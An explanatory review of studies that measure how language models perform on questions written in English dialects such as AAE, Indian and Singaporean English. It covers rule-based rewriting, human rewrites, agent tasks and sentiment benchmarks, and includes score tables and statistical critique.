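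Rules that usually work individually can also produce bad sentences when combined. In one test, speakers fully accepted 66% of the questions rewritten in Indian English, compared with 83% for Chicano English, which differs less from mainstream English and so gets fewer changes. If each change had a 95% chance of being right, a question with eight changes would be entirely right about 66% of the time.

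That test was CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. The program rewrote the questions and left the passages in mainstream English. RoBERTa's score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 81.8 in mainstream English, 81.5 in Chicano English, 79.1 in Appalachian English, 76.6 in AAE, 76.1 in Indian English and 68.8 in Singaporean English. Ziems told Stanford HAI that the drop for Singaporean English was as much as 19%, which is the 13-point gap divided by the Singaporean score. Dividing by the mainstream score, as most readers would expect, gives 16%.

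Mismatched wording between question and passage can't be the main reason the rewritten questions were harder, because scores also fell on a task with no passage. Ziems and colleagues addressed this possibility with a second task, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The score of the largest model they tried, T5-3B, fell from 71.7% to 60.7% in Singaporean English and 62.9% in Indian English.

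The size of the Singaporean gap is uncertain because no Singaporean checked the sentences. Ziems and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from two features, omitted prepositions and a construction with "one", as in "The cake John buy one always very nice to eat". Speakers of Indian English approved the rule for omitting prepositions, but no speakers rated the rule for "one".

Indian English speakers corrected the program's Indian English questions, which provides a direct check on the program. RoBERTa scored 76.1 on the program's questions and 77.7 on the corrected ones, so the program's questions made the gap look larger than it was, at 5.7 points instead of 4.1. Ziems and colleagues expected this, since the program probably uses more dialect features than the speakers would. Training on the program's Indian English questions raised the score on the corrected ones to 80.5, so the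 model evidently learned something useful about Indian English and not just about the program.

Even with adjustments, the rewritten questions will not be a sample of how people write. The atlas mostly describes speech, in spellings that linguists chose. Multi-VALUE leaves out differences in vocabulary because they don't follow general rules. It also applies features at random, while a speaker uses more or less dialect depending on the audience. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) still recommends tools of this kind to people who audit chatbots, because their developers built them for the purpose, used linguistic data and had speakers check them, though it calls Multi-VALUE "not perfect".

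### Counting losses and gains

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to more recent models in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite questions from BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ (a set of school science questions) into AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English, but left the answer options and supporting passages in mainstream English. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, which are all small and now well behind the leading systems.

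The program couldn't process every question, so MMLU shrank from 14,042 questions to 11,672, a loss of 17%. We don't know whether the missing questions would have shown a larger or smaller gap. In *EnDive* (2025), another dialect benchmark project, Multi-VALUE's success rate also varied with the dataset and the dialect.

Pan and colleagues counted the damage in two ways. One is the ordinary dialect gap. The other looks only at questions that a model answered correctly in mainstream English and asks what share it then got wrong in dialect. For Singaporean English, which had the largest losses overall, the two counts look like this:

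| Test | Model | Mainstream accuracy (%) | Singaporean accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Share of correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Gemma-2B | 71.3 | 66.5 | 4.8 | 16.7 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 79.8 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | 87.7 | 84.6 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| SciQ | Gemma-2B | 94.3 | 91.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| SciQ | Mistral 7B | 96.6 | 94.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| SciQ | GPT-4o-mini | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
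| MMLU | Gemma-2B | 34.1 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 58.5 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 68.7 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The strangest result is Gemma-2B's on MMLU, where the model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers without becoming less accurate. Of the 11,612 questions that the program changed, Gemma answered 3,957 correctly in mainstream English. In Singaporean English, it got 21.6% of those wrong, or about 855. But its accuracy was still 34.1%, or about 3,960 questions, so it must have correctly answered about 860 that it had previously got wrong.

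We should expect this from a model that is mostly guessing. MMLU has four options, so random guessing gets 25%, and Gemma isn't far above that. A program that ignored the question and picked a new option at random each time couldn't be biased against a dialect. It would average 25% in both varieties, yet it would miss 75% of the questions it had answered correctly in the first variety when it met them in the second, because each new guess has only a 25% chance of being right.

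GPT-4o-mini's losses on MMLU are more meaningful. After the rewriting, it missed about 930 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered about 600 it had previously missed. The rewriting therefore lowered its accuracy, but the gains offset about two-thirds of the losses. The "up to a 20% reduction in accuracy" in the abstract by Pan and colleagues fits the share of correct answers lost, not the difference in overall accuracy, which never exceeds 6 points in this table.

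Pan and colleagues have a reasonable argument for emphasising the losses. If a model answers a question correctly in mainstream English but fails in dialect, the dialect speaker has received worse service, and an accidental success on another question doesn't make up for it. But almost any rewording will change some of a model's answers. To show that dialect is responsible, we would want to know how many correct answers the model loses when the questions are reworded in mainstream English. The study has no such comparison, so the ordinary gap is the safer figure.

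The difference between a model's scores in two dialects can mislead if the scores cover different questions. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on MMLU in mainstream English and 65.4% in Chicano English. This 6.1-point gap is the largest in their main results, which is surprising because Chicano English is the closest of the six varieties to mainstream English. The gap is this large because the mainstream score covers 11,672 questions, while the Chicano score covers only the 6,772 that the program changed.

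We can calculate a fairer figure from their other results. GPT-4o-mini kept 95.2% of its correct answers when those 6,772 questions changed to Chicano English, and it may have gained others. If its mainstream accuracy on the same questions was *x*, then its Chicano English accuracy of 65.4% must be at least 0.952*x*. So *x* is at most 68.7%, and the gap on matched questions is at most about 3.3 points.

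The true gap is even smaller. On the questions that the program could turn into Chicano English, GPT-4o-mini answered 4,506 out of 6,772 (66.5%) correctly in mainstream English, according to an appendix. The gap on the same questions is therefore about 1.1 points. Most of the apparent 6.1-point drop arose because these questions happened to be harder. For Mistral 7B, the same correction reduces the gap from 4.4 points to about 0.4.

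This problem affects AAE less, because the program changed nearly all the questions. Across all questions, GPT-4o-mini's gap was 1.8 points on both BoolQ and MMLU and 0.7 on SciQ. These gaps are about the size of RoBERTa's in 2022, but the models and tests differ too much for the comparison to show much about progress.

### Three rules behind much of the loss

Pan and colleagues also applied the rules separately, and singled out three that reduced accuracy considerably and occur in several varieties. Existential "it" lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the 1,629 questions where it could apply. Using "y'all" for "you" lowered it by 1.3 points on 1,377 questions, and dropping the copula before a noun phrase lowered it by 1.0 point on 5,911.

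Existential "it" seems to cause the kind of misreading one would expect from its grammar. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no when asked "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", but answered yes when "is there" was changed to "is it".

In AAE, Appalachian and Southern English, one of these rules alone produced between 64% and 85% of the loss that the variety's full set of rules produced, counting only questions where the rule applies and which the model had answered correctly in mainstream English. Pan and colleagues write more broadly in their abstract that the three rules "can explain the majority of performance degradation observed in multiple dialects". But even if no question qualified for more than one rule, the three would apply to only about 27% of the questions, and they can't explain losses on the rest.

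A common feature with a mild effect can also cause more errors in total than a rare one with a strong effect. Omitting prepositions, as Singaporean speakers can, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but it applied to 28,036 questions. The result was roughly 340 fewer correct answers, compared with about 50 for existential "it".

A more basic doubt is whether the three rules produce real dialect in this setting. Some of VALUE's Atlanta speakers rejected existential "it" in questions, and Ziems and colleagues also list copula dropping in questions among VALUE's errors. Both rules appear in Pan and colleagues' example questions, such as "Alpha emission a type of what?" Multi-VALUE has no speaker rating for dropping the copula before a noun phrase. eWAVE lists "y'all" as a plural, but the program doesn't distinguish singular from plural "you". It produced "can y'all drive with a beer in texas",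 an odd way to ask about a general law.

Some of the measured drop in accuracy may come from sentences that would also puzzle speakers of the dialect, though this doesn't show that the models understand these features well. Pan and colleagues found that the rewritten questions, especially the Singaporean ones, were much harder for a language model to predict. They see this as consistent with the lower accuracy, and it is, but a model would also find it hard to predict sentences that nobody says.

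They also combined rules. On 4,452 questions where three Singaporean rules could all apply, the separate gaps added up to 1.2 points, but applying all three together produced a gap of 2.0, so the features seem to be worse in combination. The result was the opposite among previously correct answers, where the combined loss was 5.8% and the separate losses added up to 8.3%. This is partly because the sum counts an answer twice if two rules each break it, although the model can lose it only once.

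### Dialect requests to email assistants

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested much newer models on practical tasks. In EnronQA, the model answers questions using a person's email archive. In ToolTalk and WorkBench, it acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out requests. Chen and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the requests into Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English, but did not test AAE.

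They set the feature density to its maximum, "a deliberate worst case" in which the program applied every documented feature wherever it could. They also protected names, addresses and times from the rewriting, and had a language model reject any version that changed the request. This check is sensible, but it can shrink the measured gap, because the judging model may misunderstand a dialect sentence and throw out a valid item that other models would also have misunderstood.

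Unlike Pan and colleagues, they included rewrites in mainstream English for comparison. The table shows how many points OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lost relative to its score on the original requests.

| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 3.9 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Singaporean English | 2.6 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Black South African English | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
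| Nigerian English | 2.7 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain grammatical rewrite | 0.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Formal rewrite | 1.0 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Indirect rewrite | 3.2 | 22.4 | 10.7 |

EnronQA gives the clearest evidence of a dialect gap. All four varieties lowered accuracy from about 93% by a statistically significant amount, while a plain rewrite in mainstream English made no difference. The MMLU results lacked this comparison. Averaged over the four varieties, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the system failed to find the right email only 0.9 points more often. In most of the extra failures, the model was apparently given the right email and still answered incorrectly.

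The agent results are much noisier. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, and even the plain rewrite lowered the score there by 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. The 14.7-point loss in Indian English has a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 25.3 points. Formal mainstream English lowered scores about as much on ToolTalk and far more on WorkBench, where the agent often failed to start the task. Agents seem to be sensitive to changes in wording in general, including dialect.

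The gaps also depend on the model. GPT-5.4 mini lost 6.0 points on EnronQA in Singaporean English and 18.0 on ToolTalk in Black South African English, where GPT-5.6 Terra lost nothing. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, had no statistically significant loss in any variety on either test. Its ToolTalk score had less room to fall, since it completed only 39.3% of the original conversations, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. On EnronQA it started at 90.2%, much closer to GPT-5.6 Terra's 92.8%, and its result there is encouraging because it suggests that a model can handle very dense dialect grammar fairly well.

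These figures may be an upper limit on the effect of grammar alone, since few people would use every possible feature in a request to an email assistant. But real speakers could experience larger losses, because their writing also differs in vocabulary, spelling and phrasing, which Multi-VALUE barely changes. Pan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Lin, Mao and colleagues found larger losses on AAE text that people had written than on Multi-VALUE's version.

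## Benchmark questions rewritten by speakers and by language models

Rule-based rewriting changes grammar but keeps most of the wording. Speakers who put a question into their own dialect also choose different words, reorder sentences and add phrases like "feel me?", and none of these changes follows a general rule. Paying speakers to rewrite the questions would capture them, but it is slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked a language model to write the dialect instead.

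### How AAE speakers rewrote ReDial

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReDial (Reasoning with Dialect Queries), a human-written dataset. It contains 1,216 matched pairs in mainstream English and African American English (AAE), drawn from seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Source | Pairs | What the model has to do |
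|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | Write a Python function |
| MBPP | 150 | Write a Python function |
| LogicBench | 200 | Draw a conclusion from premises |
| FOLIO | 162 | Decide whether a conclusion is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither |
| GSM8K | 150 | Solve a grade-school maths problem |
| SVAMP | 150 | Solve an elementary maths problem |
| AsyncHow | 240 | Find the shortest time for a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel |

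Lin and colleagues used a data vendor to hire 13 people who described themselves as proficient AAE speakers, and gave the programming items to those with a computing background. The rewriters could add filler words but had to keep every number, unit, name and equation. The software blocked copying and pasting to discourage them from using a chatbot.

Another AAE speaker then checked that each item sounded natural. People who don't speak AAE checked that each item kept the essential information, and GPT-4o screened the items for further problems. A person reviewed everything GPT-4o flagged, and faulty items went back to the AAE speakers.

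The procedure is careful, but people who don't speak AAE may misread it just as a model might. They would send back any valid sentence that confused them, so the finished set probably leans towards AAE that outsiders can follow. The procedure also didn't have AAE speakers solve the rewritten problems, the most direct test of whether the original answers still hold.

The rewriters changed much more than a program would. In one maths item, "How much money is John missing" became "How much money John be missin'". This "be" is odd by the usual account of AAE grammar, since John's shortfall is a present fact that doesn't recur. A mocking newspaper columnist made that kind of mistake during the Oakland row, but here an AAE speaker wrote the sentence and another had the chance to correct it. Real usage may be looser than in that account, or people may overdo a dialect when they are paid to write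 in it.

Other changes have little to do with dialect. One rewriter added a remark to a programming item explaining why the first example returns "False", a hint that the original lacks. Another typed "tehn" for "then". The rewriters also reworded the instructions about how to format the answer, so a model can fail an AAE item by formatting the answer incorrectly even if it solves the problem.

### Results for the 2024 models

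Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024. They gave each model the bare question ("direct" in the table). They also prompted every model except o1-preview to reason step by step, which o1-preview does without being asked. The table shows seven of the models. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

| Model | Mainstream, direct (%) | AAE, direct (%) | Gap, direct (points) | Gap, step by step (points) |
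|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | not run |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 |

Average direct accuracy across all 13 models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%, a gap of 6.8 points. The average gap was between 5.8 and 6.9 points for each of programming, logic and maths, and 9.0 points for planning.

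The overall drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which excludes items that a model got right in both versions or wrong in both. It then compares the number of correct answers lost in AAE with the number gained, and estimates how often chance alone would produce such an imbalance. They also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance when researchers run many tests.

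Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap comes from one task, so it looks less like a general weakness in AAE. The model answered about 141 fewer items correctly in AAE, and about 113 of those were planning problems from AsyncHow, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other 976 items, the gap was about 2.9 points.

The gap between GPT-4o's mainstream and AAE scores on planning questions shrank to 10 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The mainstream score barely changed (76.2%), but the AAE score more than doubled, to 66.2%. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o already worked through the steps with the mainstream wording but more often answered straight away with the AAE wording.

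Llama 3.1 70B did the reverse on GSM8K, scoring 68.0% in mainstream English and 92.0% in AAE with direct questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the mainstream score to 86.7% and left the AAE score almost unchanged. So the direct results partly measure which wording leads a model to show its working. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because the average gap across the 12 models tested with both kinds of prompt was 7.2 points with direct questions and 7.0 with step-by-step reasoning.

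Some of the programming failures also seem to come from misread instructions. Lin and colleagues describe GPT-4o reading "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement, when the speaker was telling it what to name the function. A function with the wrong name fails the automatic tests however good the code is. Misreading the instruction still serves the user badly, but it isn't a failure of reasoning.

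### Asking the model to restate the question

If models do better in mainstream English, a simple fix would be to have them translate the question into it before answering. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested this by ending each prompt with "Let's rephrase the query in Standard English first, then answer the question". *One Language, Many Gaps*, an earlier version of the study, gives the fullest account of the test.

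Restating the questions generally raised AAE scores, but they stayed below the same models' scores on the mainstream questions without restating. Restating also tended to raise the mainstream scores, where there was nothing to translate, so some of the benefit probably came from writing more before answering. The gap is larger still when both versions are restated, which is the fairer comparison. The responses also tended to be longer, especially from GPT-4o and GPT-4, so a customer who pays by the amount of text would pay more and still get worse answers.

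Lin and colleagues then examined GPT-4o's remaining errors in maths. In one, the model turned a question about the age difference between James and his cousin into "How old is his cousin now?" The AAE version had asked how many years the two have "got between them", which some readers would take to mean their combined age, so the AAE wording may have contributed to the error. In other cases GPT-4o used irrelevant numbers, or stopped at a formula such as "30x + 255" without solving it. A better translation might not prevent errors like these.

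The model restated the AAE question and answered it in a single response, with the original question still in the prompt. A system that translated the question first and gave the answering model only the translation might do better or worse.

### The 2026 re-run on corrected items

In August 2026, Yang ran newer models on a repaired version of ReDial. The original project had renamed functions to "python_function" so that models couldn't rely on memorised solutions, but this damaged some questions. One asked for a number in the "newman conway python_function" instead of the "newman conway sequence". Yang corrected these questions, removed 16 duplicates and generally restored the source benchmark's wording.

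Yang also removed ReDial's instructions from the programming items and had a program add them, which should reduce failures involving function names. The planning problems became harder because models now had to give the answer in seconds. The table shows the average of the four task scores.

| Model | Mainstream, step by step (%) | AAE, step by step (%) | Gap, step by step (points) | Gap, no reasoning (points) |
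|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

All 16 overall scores were lower in AAE. That consistency is impressive, but the scores aren't 16 independent confirmations, because every model answered the same items. If a rewriter accidentally made a question harder, that could lower every model's score.

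Yang used McNemar's test with the same correction for multiple comparisons. We can check GPT-5.5's step-by-step result from its accuracy on each task. It answered 1,083 of 1,200 items correctly in mainstream English and 1,046 in AAE, so its errors rose by about a third, from 117 to 154. Even if the model never missed the same item in both versions, which would make the evidence weakest, chance would produce an imbalance this large only about 3% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold for a single test.

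Correcting for 16 tests could require much stronger evidence. GPT-5.5's result would certainly still be significant if the model also missed about half of those 117 items in AAE, which seems likely because a hard problem is usually hard in any dialect. The same calculation can't show that the smallest gaps are significant. For example, Qwen 3 8B had a net loss of 26 items, which chance could easily explain in the worst case.

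Results on individual tasks were less consistent. Of 64 comparisons (eight models, four tasks, with and without reasoning), the AAE score was lower than the mainstream English score in 55, equal in four and higher in five. The largest reversal was in Qwen 3 8B's step-by-step planning score, which was 68.9% in mainstream English and 74.7% in AAE. Without reasoning, six of the eight models scored below 3% on planning in both varieties. Those scores are too low to show much of a gap, which reduces the overall figure.

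The gap shows little sign of narrowing between model generations. It was 2.6 points for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and 3.1 points for GPT-5.5 two years later. The items changed in between, so this doesn't show that the gap grew, but it evidently persisted as models improved. Model size doesn't reliably predict the gap. Llama 3 70B had a much larger gap than Llama 3 8B in the original tests but a smaller one in the re-run.

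Some of the repairs may have favoured the mainstream versions. For example, Yang used GPT-5 Mini to correct the grammar of the SVAMP questions and checked the results by hand. If typing errors like "tehn" stayed in the AAE versions, they would now count towards the gap.

### Comparisons with misspelling and translation

A model might do worse on any unusual text, whether or not it is dialect. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the mainstream questions until their perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a model to predict, was higher than that of the AAE questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity was 9.4 on the mainstream questions without added errors and 17.5 on the AAE ones.

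Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium did worse on African American English (AAE) than on misspelled text with similar perplexity. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest of the three models tested, did better on AAE. Unfamiliar-looking text therefore does not fully explain the two larger models' worse results on AAE.

Yang's version of this test used nine small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The alterations included replacing, deleting or inserting random characters, scrambling capital letters, and translating the questions into languages including French and Yoruba. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average, and the other alterations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Deleting 15% of the characters raised perplexity more than AAE did but lowered accuracy less.

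Taken at face value, this shows that not every change to the text lowers scores as much as AAE does. But the losses from the other changes are suspiciously small. Deleting characters at random should remove some of the digits from the maths problems, and small models tend to be poor at Yoruba and Khmer, two of the languages used, so a loss of only a point or so is hard to believe in either case. Yang used multiple-choice versions of the items for the main experiments, so lucky guesses may have made these losses look smaller, though they would have done the same to the AAE loss.

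Even if the figures are right, the rewriting itself may have made some problems harder. A person might add a confusing aside or make a question vaguer, which a program that swaps characters wouldn't do. Yang used a model that scores how similar two texts are to check that dialect pairs keep their meaning, but only for rule-based rewrites and tweets, not ReDial. The check is also crude, because on the tweets, mainstream text with 5% of its characters replaced at random scored as more similar to the original than the AAE version did.

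There is no comparison set of the same problems rewritten by people in casual mainstream English. If models also lost 3 points on that set, the cause would be informal phrasing rather than AAE.

### Dialect written by a language model

ReDial's 13 rewriters produced about 1,200 items in one dialect. A language model could produce far more, in many dialects, at little cost. AAVENUE (Gupta, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to translate benchmark items into AAE and found that models did worse on the translations.

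Several of the same researchers then built *EnDive*, which covers five dialects and tests language understanding, algorithmic reasoning, maths and logic. They used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few examples of the task. Here each example would pair a mainstream sentence with its dialect version, and the model would then rewrite a new sentence in the same way. Native speakers had verified the examples.

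Lin and colleagues object that a model used as a translator may have the same biases that the benchmark is supposed to reveal. For example, a translating model that treats habitual "be" as another way to say "is" would turn "Sue is at the grocery store now" into "Sue be at the grocery store now", and the benchmark would keep the original answer. A tested model that makes the same mistake would get the item right, while one that interprets AAE correctly might get it wrong.

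Translation by a model could also make the measured gap too large. If most of the AAE in the model's training data comes from jokes and song lyrics, it might produce a caricature that no speaker would write. Using one company's model to translate and another's to answer helps only a little, since both were probably trained on much the same text.

To address this problem, *EnDive* gives the model examples from native speakers. These should steer it away from crude stereotypes, and they are better than only telling it to "write in AAE". But a few examples can't illustrate every feature of a dialect, so the rest still depends on the model. Speakers who rate the rewritten questions notice sentences that sound wrong, but they are less likely to notice when a natural-sounding sentence has changed in meaning, unless they also see the original or work out the answer themselves.

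### Gap sizes by rewriting method

The measured gaps in AAE are generally larger when speakers rewrite the questions than when a rule-based program does. The figures for rule-based rewriting come from the earlier experiments with VALUE and from Pan and colleagues.

| Who rewrote the items | Test | Models | AAE gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Five GLUE tasks | RoBERTa | -1.4 to 2.2 |
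| A program | BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ | GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| AAE speakers | ReDial, direct questions | 13 models from 2024 or earlier | 0.9 to 11.6 |
| AAE speakers | Repaired ReDial | Eight models in the 2026 re-run | 1.5 to 5.7 |

These rows differ in tasks and models as well as in rewriting method. A multi-step maths problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a yes/no question, so the table alone can't show that human rewriting causes the difference.

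Lin and colleagues provide a much better comparison, because they also applied rule-based AAE features to the ReDial items. Across the five models they tested, accuracy generally fell as the density of features rose, but even at the highest density the drop was usually far smaller than with the speakers' versions. Phi-3 Mini was again the exception, and its accuracy dropped more with the rule-based versions than with the speakers' versions.

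They attribute the difference to phrasing that grammatical rules miss. The word pieces that best distinguished the AAE items from the mainstream ones included "up", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" isn't a known AAE feature, but it appears in phrases such as "wrap it up", which replaced "encode the answer". Items with more of these distinguishing pieces tended to show larger drops for GPT-4o, with a correlation of -0.32. The correlation was -0.26 for a list of 12 well-documented AAE words and spellings.

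Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them is small. They may also partly reflect the type of task, since GPT-4o's losses were concentrated in the planning problems, whose long prompts have room for many such words. One of the confusing phrases that Lin and colleagues list, "4 fewer boxes of apple pie than on Sunday", is mainstream English. Human rewriting seems to produce larger gaps than rule-based rewriting, but it isn't clear how much of the extra loss comes from AAE and how much from less precise wording.

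Models scored lower on AAVENUE's model-written translations than on the originals, which shows that the translations were harder for them, but not whether they were harder than what an AAE speaker would have written. To find out, researchers would need to have a language model and AAE speakers translate the same items, then test the same models on both versions.

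## Tests on text that dialect speakers wrote or said

Rewriting studies start from existing test questions, whereas reviews, tweets, letters and recorded conversations show how people use a dialect for their own purposes. These texts are closer to what a model has to handle in real use, but they are much harder to compare across dialects. An Indian and an Australian restaurant review describe different restaurants, and they may differ in length, formality and how openly the writer complains. Dialect is therefore only one possible reason if a model does worse on the Indian reviews.

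### Reviews and comments from three countries

*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) is a test of sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English. Its text comes from Google reviews of places in each country's cities and from comments on Reddit forums such as "melbourne" and "IndiaSpeaks". The researchers skipped reviews of tourist attractions to avoid visitors' reviews. They kept only two-star and four-star reviews, because a small model could already distinguish one-star from five-star reviews almost perfectly.

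Someone who posts in a Melbourne forum may not write recognisably Australian English. As a check, an Indian and a British annotator guessed the variety of 300 texts. Their agreement with the true source, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.41 for the Indian annotator and 0.34 for the British one. They agreed with each other even less, at 0.26, though they did best on Indian texts. These scores more naturally suggest that many of the texts, especially the Australian and British ones, contain little that identifies a variety, although Srirag and colleagues conclude that the collection represents the three varieties well.

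For each country, one person labelled the texts and a second person relabelled 50 of them. The two Indian labellers agreed slightly more often than the two Australian ones on both sentiment and sarcasm, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain lower scores on Indian text.

Srirag and colleagues then trained nine models, from BERT (2018) to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, separately on each variety and tested them on that same variety. The scores below are macro F-scores, which run from 0 to 1, averaged over the nine models. The F-score for a label combines the share of texts with that label that the model found and the share of the model's guesses of that label that were right. The macro F-score is the average of the two labels' F-scores.

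| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment score, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm score, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average words per review | 64 | 44 | 72 |
| Average words per comment | 52 | 27 | 38 |
| Share of comments that are sarcastic | 42% | 13% | 22% |

Indian English comes last in all three tests, but the sarcasm result is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that caught 70% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged 20% of sincere ones from every country would score 0.75 on the Australian comments, 0.72 on the British and 0.66 on the Indian, because false alarms outnumber correct catches when sarcasm is rare. A model equally good at all three varieties would therefore produce the same ranking as the real results, with an even wider spread. The models also had only about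 220 sarcastic Indian comments to learn from, compared with about 740 Australian ones.

This explanation fails for the Google reviews, where about three-quarters of the texts are positive in every country. The models didn't lack Indian examples either, since they trained on 1,648 Indian reviews and only 946 Australian ones. Qwen averaged 0.45 on the reviews, which suggests that its training went wrong. But the other eight models must still have averaged at most 0.73 on Indian reviews and at least 0.92 on Australian ones.

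Length may account for some of the difference. *BESSTIE*'s pilot study, *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), found that models generally do better on longer reviews, and the Indian reviews are the shortest. The choice of label may matter more. In an early trial, Srirag and colleagues used the star ratings as labels instead of an annotator's judgement, and a small model, DistilBERT, scored 0.79 on Australian reviews, 0.76 on Indian and 0.81 on British. One small model isn't much evidence, but it is hard to attribute the gap to Indian English itself when it can be 0.03 under some conditions and 0.30 under others.

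Srirag and colleagues looked for dialect effects more directly by reading a sample of the errors made by Mistral, their best model. They found 97 dialect features in 90 misclassified Indian texts, but only 9 in 70 misclassified Australian texts. They take this as a sign that Indian features cause difficulty. But they didn't count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly. If those also average about one feature each, the features don't explain the errors.

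*BESSTIE* contains no American text either, so it can't measure a gap against mainstream American English. Its follow-up, *Nek Minit* (2025), tests whether models can explain sarcasm, using 150 sarcastic texts each from Australia, India and an existing American dataset. Using only sarcastic texts removes the problem of unequal sarcasm rates, although the American texts still come from a different source.

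Researchers have tested newer models on *BESSTIE*, but the published scores don't show whether the Indian gap has closed. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any dialect training, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B scored between 85% and 87% on sentiment and between 34% and 38% on sarcasm. These scores pool the three varieties, and all three models are small.

### Guessing the hidden word

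A conversation contains more dialect than a short review. *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2024) used transcripts of pairs of people playing a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and the other tries to guess it. The transcripts come from *MD3* (2023), a collection of American, Indian and Nigerian dialogues.

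Srirag and colleagues kept the American and Indian games in which the human guesser succeeded, cut each transcript at the winning guess and hid the word. In the resulting test, M-MD3, the model has to supply the hidden word. Nobody has to label the transcripts, because the word the guesser found is the correct answer.

They also made two altered sets as controls. They used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based rewriting program, to put the American conversations into Indian English, and they asked GPT-4 to "normalise" the Indian conversations by removing dialect. The table gives the percentage of hidden words that each model got right without extra training.

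| Conversations | Number tested | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4, choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 311 | 67.8 | 52.7 | 60.5 | 78.8 |
| American, rewritten as Indian | 250 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 74.4 |
| Indian | 160 | 45.6 | 34.4 | 43.8 | 72.5 |
| Indian, normalised | 131 | 45.8 | 39.7 | 45.8 | 77.1 |

GPT-4's gap between American and Indian conversations is 22.2 points, far larger than the gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points that rule-based rewriting into Indian English produced on CoQA. It is too large to be due to chance, even with so few conversations.

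Indian grammar doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between GPT-4's scores on the American conversations (67.8%) and the Indian ones (45.6%). Adding Indian grammar to the American conversations lowered GPT-4's score by only 7.8 points, and removing it from the Indian ones raised the score by 0.2. GPT-3.5 gained 5.3 points when the Indian grammar was removed, but still scored well below its result on the American conversations.

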